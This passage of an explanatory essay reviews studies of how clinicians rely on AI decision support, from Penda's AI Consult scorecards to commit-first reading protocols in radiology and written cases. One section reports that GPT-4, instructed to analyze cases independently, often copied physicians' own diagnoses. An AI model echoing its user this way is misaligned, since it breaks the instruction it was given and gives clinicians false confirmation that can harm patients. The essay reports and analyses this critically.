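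Those sessions gave clinicians selective outcome feedback, because Penda chose cases in which following the AI had worked. Champions and managers did tell clinicians about the tool's limits. Still, people learn from successful cases to follow alerts more often, and get little help in spotting a bad one.

By the end of the study, the left-in-red rate had fallen to 20% in the AI group and was still 40% in the other group. To check whether care had also improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Errors were less common in the AI group, and the table shows by how much.

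| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction from March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These reductions are relative. The 16.0% for diagnosis means about 5.5 fewer visits with an error in every 100, from roughly 34.5 to 29. Visits also took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes of the clinician's time compared with 13.0 in the other group.

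### How much the scorecards contributed

Penda randomized who got AI Consult, which gives good evidence that the tool, together with everything Penda did to promote it, reduced errors in clinicians' notes and decisions. The evidence about feedback is much weaker, because everyone who had the tool also got scorecards, coaching, champions and public credit at about the same time. We can't tell how much of the reduction, if any, came from the scorecards.

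The software also improved between the two periods. In the first month, the tool responded slowly when many clinicians were using it, and red alerts did not always appear. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. According to OpenAI, Penda also removed pointless alerts, such as those about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take. Coaches persuaded clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had left for the pharmacy.

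During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts. Some of the early left-in-red visits may likewise have had nothing to do with under-reliance, since clinicians can't respond to an alert that doesn't appear.

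The benefit for diagnosis may not even have grown. The confidence interval ran from 5.6% more errors to 17.1% fewer in the first month, and from 6.9% to 24.2% fewer in the later period. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that if the true effect had stayed the same, a gap at least as large as that between the two estimated reductions (6.4% and 16.0%) would appear by chance nearly one time in five. The evidence for a real increase is stronger for history-taking, but the estimated benefit for the choice of tests shrank slightly.

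Much of the fall in the left-in-red rate may have come from visits that never turned red. The share of visits in which the software's first response to any section was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other. This difference could account for 10 to 15 points of the final 20-point gap. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the software was less likely to mark red. Notes in the AI group were longer from the start and grew further, to a median of 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 in the other group. Both explanations could be true, because a fuller history is often a sign of better care.

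The clinicians who most needed to improve did not sustain their improvement. The left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero for the clinician who performed better than 90% of colleagues, but it rose again towards the end of the study for the clinician whom 90% of colleagues outperformed. Korom and colleagues suspect that the lowest-performing clinicians had lost interest in the tool. Such clinicians can learn from a ranking that they ignore more alerts than their peers, but not which of those alerts were right.

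OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyze and write it, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and sells the model inside the tool. The raters didn't know which group a visit belonged to, so they could hardly have favored the AI on purpose. But blinding them does not prevent favorable choices in the analysis or the write-up. The emphasis on "active deployment" also suits OpenAI, which argues in its summary that model performance "is no longer the limiting factor".

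### What a compliance score rewards

A clinician can lower a left-in-red rate only by making decisions that the software doesn't mark red, which helps patients only when the software is right. Korom and colleagues tested this by comparing the software's final color with the physicians' ratings. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error of each type.

| Final color | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
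|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis, the colors were clearly informative, since errors were more than twice as common in red visits as in green ones. But physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits whose diagnosis was left in red, so a clinician who revised all those diagnoses to improve their score would have changed many acceptable ones. For the choice of tests, color and error had no visible relationship, although there were few red visits and the estimate for them is imprecise. A clinician could have improved their score by ordering the tests the software recommended, with no evidence that the patients needed them.

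However, the 46.2% probably understates the accuracy of the red alerts. Clinicians who had the tool had already fixed some of the real errors, so mistaken alerts would make up a larger share of the visits left in red. Also, when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the diagnosis contained an error was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this makes red and green visits look more similar than they are.

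There is another sign that clinicians may have been writing their notes to score well with the AI. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while physicians' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues mention as a possible reason Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. Notes that clinicians had adjusted to score well with one OpenAI model might also get better ratings from another.

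Scoring clinicians on their patients' outcomes would have been harder and possibly worse. Penda phoned patients eight days after a visit, but only 38.5% responded, and about 96% of those felt better, whichever group of clinicians had treated them. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if physicians judged that Penda had given them an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this depended on whether patients got the medicine they felt they needed. A score that marked clinicians down when patients went elsewhere would therefore have rewarded bad prescribing.

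A fairer scorecard would need someone to judge whether the alerts were sound. Experts could do this for a small random sample of each clinician's red alerts. The clinician would then see the share of sound alerts they acted on and the share of unsound alerts they rejected. Given how often Penda's raters disagreed, each alert would probably need at least two reviewers.

### The randomized trial that followed

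Four days after that study ended, a team including three of its researchers began a trial in the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time they added no incentives to use the tool. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against the idea that better written diagnoses must mean healthier patients.

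Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. Expert reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group.

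Unlike the scorecard study, the trial also asked experts to judge the quality of the alerts. They reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, so they fully followed at most 21% of the 918 safe and appropriate alerts. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. This looks like a lot of under-reliance on the alerts that the software had marked as most serious.

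Comparing these figures with the earlier study can't show whether clinicians stop following the AI's advice once the scorecards go away, because the two measures are too different. The software's final verdict determines whether a visit counts as left in red, whereas experts in the trial judged whether the clinician had followed a particular piece of advice. Penda's ordinary audits, peer review and performance feedback also continued during the trial, and some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult, with coaching, only weeks before. To learn what the feedback adds, Penda would have to give everyone the tool and randomize who receives scorecards.

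The trial also shows why primary care clinicians can learn so little from their own results. Its 103 clinicians had 196 treatment failures over 12 weeks, an average of fewer than two each. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates in WEMU's report that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Since thousands of patients are too few to show whether the tool prevents treatment failures, no clinician could tell from a few hundred.

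### Experience without designed feedback

Clinicians might learn when to trust an AI just by working with it. In the lung-clot study, the share of positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%, which may reflect this kind of learning. The study's evidence about working with AI comes from 62,915 of its roughly 117,000 scans, because the other 54,150 date from before the software arrived.

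Goldsmith-Pinkham gives three possible reasons for the fall. Radiologists may have seen that flagged patients usually did have clots and trusted the software accordingly. They may have developed automation bias. Or the hospital's incentives may have favored agreement, since a radiologist who overrules a correct flag risks a missed diagnosis and a lawsuit.

A hypothetical example shows how learning would differ from simple deference. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags are right, and radiologists at first reject 20 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A year later they reject only 12 of every 100 flags, which could be many different combinations of right and wrong ones.

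| Per 100 flags | First year | Second year, if they learned | Second year, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags rejected (of 88) | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong flags rejected (of 12) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| All rejections | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 96 | 84 |

The hospital would see the same fall in rejections whether its radiologists had learned to judge the flags better or merely deferred to the software. Deference alone would also lead to more correct decisions, because most of the flags they used to reject were right. To tell the two apart, independent experts would have to reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the software's output or the original report. If the radiologists had learned, they would reject fewer correct flags but about as many wrong ones. If both kinds of rejection fell by a similar proportion, deference would be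 the better explanation.

Five of the eight hospital sites also started using the software between July 2020 and July 2022, and the vendor kept improving how it displayed alerts. The average radiologist was active in the data for less than two years, so many of those who accepted flags later were different people from those who had rejected them at the start. To get a baseline, the hospital could run the software on scans from before 2019, much as Penda ran hidden alerts for its control group, and measure how often radiologists disagreed with the software when they couldn't see its flags.

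The diagnosis rate doesn't settle the question either. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so if nothing else had changed, accepting 88% of its flags instead of 70% should have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate, but it varied between 7% and 14% over the years, so they could easily have missed a rise of two percentage points.

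As at Penda, the average improved but some people got worse. Radiologists at the 95th percentile of disagreement with the software rejected about 65% of its flags at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that some radiologists became too deferential and later regained their independence. Small numbers may explain part of this pattern. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which means about seven flags a year, so one different decision would change that radiologist's yearly rejection rate by 14 percentage points. If a hospital sent out personal scorecards every year, many of its radiologists' rankings would depend largely on luck.

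The software's records of mouse movements show another difficulty with scoring behavior. Radiologists who hovered over the key image for 8% of positive alerts accepted about 81% of the software's positive findings, as did those who hovered for 45% of alerts. Those who hovered for 26% accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham interprets this to mean that the radiologists who hovered least ignored the alerts and relied on their own judgment, while those who hovered most examined the evidence closely and found reasons to reject some findings. These two groups need opposite advice, but a scorecard that counted only rejections would give them similar scores.

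### Randomized feedback and planted errors

A proper test of outcome feedback would give some clinicians the right answers after their decisions and withhold them from others, then measure both switch rates on new cases. *Knowing About Knowing* ran a similar test with logic puzzles, and its tutorial seemed to help only people who had overrated themselves. Feedback on results can therefore change reliance within a single session, but puzzles have clear answers, which clinical cases often lack.

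A clinical version with real AI advice would have to be large. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the clinician's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions (6.5%). If feedback lowered the rate of switching to the wrong answer in such cases from 35% to 25%, a trial would need about 325 of them per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change. That would take about 5,000 decisions per group, and more because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

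Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that employers do the same in everyday work. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the AI's advice worse and checks whether the user follows it. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. A user who accepts the planted error gets a warning, and one who keeps failing might have to take a course.

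In their medical example, an AI system that drafts replies to patients' emails would insert a small but important medical mistake in perhaps one draft in a thousand. If the doctor tried to send it, the software would block the message and show the doctor what was wrong. Doctors could suspend the drills when they had urgent messages to answer. Hunter and colleagues accept that some workplaces are too dangerous for live drills and should run them only in training.

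The advantage of a drill is immediate outcome feedback. The investigator created the mistake and so knows the right answer without waiting years for a diagnosis. Drills also reveal errors that go unnoticed in ordinary practice, such as accepting a wrong all-clear from the AI.

A drill is a weak test of an individual doctor, though. A doctor who sends 20 such emails a day would meet one planted error every 50 working days, or four or five a year. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice 65% of the time. A doctor who resisted at that rate would pass two drills in a row 42% of the time, so passing two is weak evidence that a doctor checks reliably. Failing is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who misses a planted error may not know the right answer and would have been wrong without the AI too.

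Drills could also make clinicians too suspicious of the AI, because the feedback covers only planted AI errors. Hunter and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend a debriefing that explains how AI can also catch illnesses that people overlook. A hospital could go further by adding past cases with confirmed diagnoses in which the AI was right and most clinicians were wrong. Clinicians would then also get feedback on good advice they rejected.

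Hunter and colleagues have not tested drills, but they outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. The first group would work alone and the second would have AI advice. The third would have the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with planted errors, and would learn immediately whether they had been fooled. If the third group followed bad advice less often than the second but scored lower overall, the drill would have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. In a footnote, they suggest an optional fourth group that would see the same planted errors without being told about them. The trial needs this group to show whether any change came from the feedback or only from seeing the AI make an obvious mistake.

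## Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer

Feedback reaches clinicians after they have made a decision. A commit-first protocol changes the decision itself, because the clinician has to record an answer before seeing the AI's. It has four steps:

1. The clinician examines the image or case while the software hides the AI's output.
2. The clinician records an answer, such as "recall" or "no recall", and the software saves it.
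3. The software reveals the AI's answer.
4. The clinician keeps or changes the first answer and records a final one.

Suppose a radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram and records "no recall". The software then outlines a region in the left breast and gives it a score of 85. She looks at that region again and decides whether to recall the woman. In concurrent reading, she would have seen the outline from the start and might have gone straight to it and searched the rest of the image less thoroughly.

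The second step matters because people easily revise an unrecorded impression without noticing. A radiologist who has only thought "probably clear" can see a high AI score and believe she had doubts all along. Saving first answers also gives hospitals data that most of them lack. Once the true diagnoses are known, they can calculate both switch rates from ordinary work, without a reader study.

### One anchor in place of another

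Anchoring occurs when early information influences a later judgment too much. In concurrent reading, the AI's answer can be the anchor. Recording a diagnosis first removes that anchor, but the clinician's own diagnosis can then become one.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why people don't like to change an answer they have just recorded. Reopening a finished task takes effort, much like returning to work after an interruption. People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Some research suggests that people regret reversed decisions more, even when the reversal improved the result.

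Reluctance to change a first answer should lower both the wrong switch rate, which helps clinicians who were right, and the correct switch rate, which harms those who were wrong. Recording a diagnosis first could still improve both rates if it made clinicians think harder about each disagreement with the AI. A radiologist who has already noted what she saw can more easily ask whether the AI has found something new, a question the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment seem to have neglected.

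Concurrent reading gives no switch rates, so researchers have to compare final answers between protocols, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Only some of the experiments below allow this comparison.

### The second-reader rule

Commit-first reading is older than today's AI. Manufacturers of early computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marked possible cancers on mammograms, intended it as a second reader. The radiologist finished an unaided read, then switched on the marks and looked again at the marked places. Under the usual instructions, she could add a finding because of a mark but should not drop one because it had no mark.

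A one-sided rule prevents a dangerous error, in which a radiologist finds a cancer and then dismisses it because the software did not mark it. But it also keeps the software from reducing false alarms, because the radiologist can't drop a finding. AI support reduced false alarms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, but a strict second-reader rule would have prevented any part of that reduction that came from dropping findings.

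Screening programs now differ in whether radiologists interpret a mammogram before considering the AI's findings. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes two of these programs. In Córdoba, Spain, from March 2021 to March 2022, radiologists could see the AI's findings while they interpreted each mammogram. In the Capital Region of Denmark, radiologists are instructed to evaluate the mammogram themselves before considering the AI's marks, which appear only on mammograms that the AI rates as suspicious.

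After the Danish program introduced AI, cancer detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%. These figures can't show whether the order of reading helped, because the AI also decided which mammograms would have one reader instead of two, and the study compared the periods before and after its introduction.

Whether radiologists assess an image before or after seeing the software's output may matter less for finding abnormalities than for judging them. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies, mostly of detection software, in which the two orders produced similar results. The paper suggests that in detection, the radiologist checks both her own suspicious areas and the software's, whichever come first. In diagnosis, the software assesses the same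 lump that the radiologist has just judged, so if they disagree, she has to choose between the two assessments.

In their own diagnostic experiment, three breast radiologists rated lumps on ultrasound images from 500 cases, first alone and then again after seeing the software's assessment. At least four weeks later, they rated 450 of the cases with the assessment visible from the start. The table shows the area under the curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The software alone scored 0.86.

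| Radiologist | Alone | Software after own answer | Software from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Seeing the software's assessment after giving their own answer closed just over a quarter of the gap between the radiologists and the software on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant for any of the three. Seeing it from the start closed more than half of the gap on average, and that improvement was significant for all three.

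All three radiologists did the concurrent round last, so some of its advantage could have come from practice with the cases or the software. Some of the researchers also worked for Koios Medical, the vendor. The result fits the idea that recording an answer first makes people resist better advice, but Barinov and colleagues did not separate right advice from wrong, so we can't tell how much wrong advice the radiologists avoided by resisting.

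### Forcing people to think

Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that a person has to think about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 members of the public. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the researchers set it to misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

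In the first of three forcing designs, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these added a warning when the AI was unsure. Other participants had no AI.

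When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time in the forcing designs and 64% of the time in the designs that showed the suggestion immediately. They got 27% of those meals right with forcing and 8% with immediate suggestions. People with no AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all meals, people got 57% of ingredients right with the forcing designs and 56% with the others. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but hardly changed the total, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. These averages imply that, in meals where the advice was correct, people picked the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. This 5-point loss is only a rough estimate, but its direction is what we would expect if people anchored on their own answers.

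The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the main results combine them. A 30-second wait contributes as much to those results as recording an answer first, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than it supports recording an answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to dislike the designs that helped them. Participants who trusted the AI more, or who said they would like to use the system often, did worse when it was wrong. Average ratings of willingness to use the system often differed only slightly, at 3.62 out of 5 for forcing designs and 3.78 for the others, and the difference could be chance. However, participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

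The benefit also depended on the person. When the advice about a meal was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding thought correctly chose both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%. The other participants went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Physicians probably differ in this way too, and a tired physician may behave more like the second group.

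### Veterinary radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists doing their usual kind of work at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output and could then revise them.

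The reference answer for each finding was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The researchers chose images on which those radiologists had often disagreed, so some of the reference answers are doubtful. By this standard, the AI was right on 94% of findings, concurrent readers on 91% and commit-first readers on 90%. All three figures are high because only 7% of the findings were present and most of the rest were easy to rule out.

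Readers who saw the AI's answer while reading agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for readers who recorded their own diagnosis first. The gap was wider when the AI flagged a finding, which the first group reported 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

For findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, where the reference answers are most reliable, the researchers also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong advice:

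| | AI visible from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance. Radiologists scored 2 points lower with a diagnosis recorded first when the AI was right, and 4 points higher when it was wrong. If both differences are real, recording a diagnosis first would help overall only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about one in twenty.

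Most of the extra agreement among concurrent readers involved findings of little medical importance. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, concurrent readers reported it in 67% of cases and commit-first readers in 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have thought harder about findings that could kill the animal, regardless of what the AI had flagged.

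The clearest result is that readers who recorded their answers before seeing the AI's rarely revised them, changing 70 of 10,560. Forty-seven of those changes added a finding that the AI had flagged, and 18 removed one that it had not flagged. These 65 changes resolved about 5% of the readers' initial disagreements with the AI.

The accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of those disagreements, so even if every change towards the AI was a correction, the correct switch rate was only about 8%. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also recorded a diagnosis first, and their correct switch rate was 64%, so recording a diagnosis doesn't always make clinicians this reluctant to change it.

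The kind of advice may explain part of the difference. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study read a written answer with sources, which gave them reasons to reconsider. The veterinary radiologists saw a probability for each finding and a red triangle beside those above 60%. They also had 33 answers to recheck for each image, all of which they had just given, and they often spent little time on the image once the AI's output appeared.

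Concurrent readers seem to have taken disagreement with the AI more seriously. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in 22% of cases, versus 9% for commit-first readers. They also called the AI useful for 36% of images, versus 17%. Both comparisons are uncertain, since some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that people who have already recorded a diagnosis pay less attention to the AI.

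### Altered recommendations on mammograms

Pesapane led a mammography study, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, that compared the two orders when the advice was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope describes it in *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first round and had AI recommendations in the second. The third round added heatmaps, colored overlays showing the areas that most influenced the AI.

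The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion without telling the radiologists, so the altered advice was wrong but plausible. For some mammograms the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and for others after an initial read.

In the second round, radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own diagnosis. When they saw it afterward, they changed a correct diagnosis to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). If we treat the readings as independent, the true difference could be anything from 12 percentage points in favor of diagnosing first to 8 points against it.

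The two percentages also measure slightly different things. When the advice came first, some radiologists who followed it might have given the same wrong answer alone, and those cases aren't over-reliance. When the radiologists answered first, only those whose first answer was right could switch to the wrong one, but the 180 readings apparently include some where the first answer was wrong. Unaided, the radiologists were right on about 86% of the mammograms with unaltered advice. If their first answers were also right on 86% of these 180 readings, they switched to the wrong answer in about 39% of the cases they had initially got right. On this evidence, answering first gave them little protection against plausible errors in the AI's advice.

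Heatmaps made a much bigger difference than order, with both rates falling to between 17% and 18%. But the heatmap round came last, so the radiologists may have grown more wary of the AI by then. Half the mammograms showed cancer and almost a third of the recommendations were wrong, so these rates don't describe ordinary screening. AuntMinnieEurope does not report whether order affected how well the radiologists used correct advice. The researchers still suggest that a safer workflow may need radiologists to read the images unaided first and write down their impression.

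Gommers tested a milder change in timing at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The AI gave each mammogram an overall score and marked suspicious regions. The marks appeared either as soon as the radiologist opened the mammogram or only on request. The radiologists' performance and reading time did not differ significantly between the two versions. They performed better when the AI was accurate and worse when it was not, so they were susceptible to automation bias.

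Most of the radiologists preferred to request the marks. They reacted more favorably than the veterinary radiologists did to recording a diagnosis first, perhaps because a button leaves the choice to the radiologist. But the overall score was visible from the start in both versions, and nobody had to record an answer before seeing the marks. A radiologist who opens a mammogram and sees a high score knows that the AI rated it as suspicious, even if she doesn't yet know where the marks are. Some of the radiologists said they would have liked to hide the score as well, but Gommers did not test this.

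### AI as first or second opinion on written cases

Language models give clinicians more than a score to consider, and they can respond to what the clinician thinks. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used this to build a more elaborate commit-first protocol, which they tested between December 2024 and January 2025. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze a case independently, then compare its analysis with the physician's in a table listing points of agreement and criticisms of each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

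Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used when they found almost no benefit from GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two orders. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The 43 in the AI-second group answered with conventional resources like medical websites, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided what to revise.

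| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (confidence interval from 1.7 points worse with AI first to 7.6 points better). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, while the two groups scored nearly the same on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point difference is worth taking seriously, but it was one of several secondary comparisons.

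The study had no separate group without AI, so the 75% baseline is the average for the AI-second group's first answers. That group's 7-point gain is therefore a before-and-after change in the same physicians, and a second look at the case could have produced some of it even without advice. The AI-first group's gain is measured against different physicians, who had been told to answer first and knew they could revise later.

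The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All three are above the physicians' scores in both groups, but the difference was not significant. The researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers for this comparison and had to assume that the first three next steps it listed were its best.

The trial did not separate cases by whether the AI was right, so the switch rate is unknown for both orders, though the AI-second group gives a partial view. After physicians in that group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so nearly one in five changes was for the worse. (The reported counts of better, worse and unchanged cases total 147, although the group completed 146.) Some of the 12 declines may have come from wrong advice and others from physicians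 misusing good advice.

These physicians were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. Fourteen of the 43 never discussed a case with the AI beyond pasting in the required text, but even these 14 all changed something in their answers. However, a change could be as small as adding a piece of evidence for a diagnosis, which is easier to accept than a different diagnosis.

### The AI also has to answer first

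The software put the AI-second group at another disadvantage. Physicians pasted their answers into the system together with the case, so the AI could read their diagnoses before giving its own. The AI was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's input, but it did not reliably do so.

Everett and colleagues checked this afterwards in 58 of the AI's analyses, 29 from each group. Each physician listed three possible diagnoses and the AI listed five. When the AI had seen the physician's list, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the researchers instead compared the AI-second physicians' lists with analyses from the AI-first group, which the AI had written without seeing any physician's answers, all three diagnoses appeared in only 3% of cases. The AI's recommended next steps also overlapped completely with the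 physician's more often when it had seen them, in 52% of cases compared with 24%.

The sample came from only two of the six cases, but a difference between roughly 14 and one out of 29 is too large to dismiss as chance. The researchers connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sycophancy may come from training that rewards the answers people like best.

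Copying harms the protocol in two ways. First, it leaves less room for correction. If the physician's three diagnoses fill three of the AI's five places, only two remain for diagnoses the physician has not considered, and a physician can't switch to a correct diagnosis that the AI doesn't list.

The second harm is false confirmation. Suppose a physician is 50% sure of a diagnosis. An independent AI would list that diagnosis in 90% of cases where the diagnosis is right and 30% where it is wrong. Seeing it on the AI's list then multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 75%. But suppose the AI copies the physician's diagnosis half the time. The diagnosis would then appear on the list in 95% of cases where it is right and 65% where it is wrong, so agreement should raise the probability to only 59%. A physician who doesn't know about the copying would be too confident.

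This makes the comparison between the two orders hard to interpret. The AI-second group may have scored lower because physicians held on to their first answers or because the AI repeated those answers. Only the first explanation would be an argument against having physicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

A commit-first protocol therefore needs two independent answers. The software should send the case to the AI without the clinician's opinion and save the reply. It can then show both answers together and, if useful, ask the AI to compare them. Everett and colleagues showed that telling the AI to ignore the clinician's answer is not enough to keep its own answer independent. The same problem arises when a language model reads patient notes that already contain a working diagnosis, but not when software reads only an image.

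### Similar cases in place of an answer

Another way to protect independent judgment is to give clinicians evidence without an AI diagnosis of the patient. A retrieval system finds similar past cases and shows them with their known diagnoses. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a chest X-ray could compare it with similar shadows, some of which turned out to be pneumonia.

One version of this idea is two-factor retrieval, named after the login method that requires both a password and a code. The AI influences the diagnosis only if the system finds suitable cases and the clinician recognizes that they match. If the system retrieves the wrong cases, a radiologist may notice that they look nothing like her patient's image, whereas a probability alone would give her no sign of the error.

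The clinician still isn't fully independent, because the selection of cases can reveal the AI's diagnosis, as when all five retrieved X-rays show pneumonia. The second check can also fail when a clinician who has already made up her mind dismisses a good match over small differences between the images. Retrieval may therefore lower the correct switch rate too, so a trial should test it with right and wrong retrievals and report the results separately.

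### Reading time and liability

Committing first adds a step, but it took little extra time in these experiments. The veterinary radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds per image in either order. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that concurrent readers may have spent longer considering the AI's output. But when asked whether the AI had helped them work faster, commit-first readers gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among concurrent readers.

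Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per written case with AI second and 631 with AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the AI-second group had not always followed the instructions, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers. Excluding those six raised the group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference, now 92 seconds, statistically significant. At that rate, a physician with 20 such cases a day would need about half an hour more.

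The figure of six out of 43 also raises a concern about compliance, because a member of the research team ran each session. Clinicians in a busy clinic would not have that supervision and could enter a hasty first answer just to see the AI's. The hospital would then have a slower workflow without getting an independent diagnosis.

A saved first answer could also matter in court. It can show that a radiologist examined the scan properly before consulting the AI, which is harder to prove if she read it only once, with the AI's output visible. But it can also show that she found the abnormality and then dropped it because the AI disagreed. Mock jurors in the brain-bleed experiment responded to the AI's error rate, and jurors may also care whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice.

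### Fewer wrong switches, and fewer correct ones

Two of the experiments can be used to compare the protocols separately when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. The table shows how accuracy changed when people had to think or answer before seeing the advice, compared with seeing it immediately.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, three forcing designs | about 5 points lower | 19 points higher |
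| Dog X-rays, commit-first | 2 points lower | 4 points higher |

In both, people made better use of their own judgment when the AI was wrong and worse use of the AI when it was right. Committing first therefore probably makes people less likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The breast-ultrasound results fit this pattern, since the radiologists gained less from an AI that was better than they were. The altered-mammogram results raise doubts about how much committing first protects medical experts from the AI's errors. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it raises the correct switch rate.

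Its value therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, as with any intervention that moves both rates in the same direction. Based on the figures for the meals, forcing would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases, and for the dog X-rays the threshold was a third. Diagnostic AI good enough to deploy should usually be wrong less often than that, so a hospital that used the protocol for every case would probably lose some accuracy on average.

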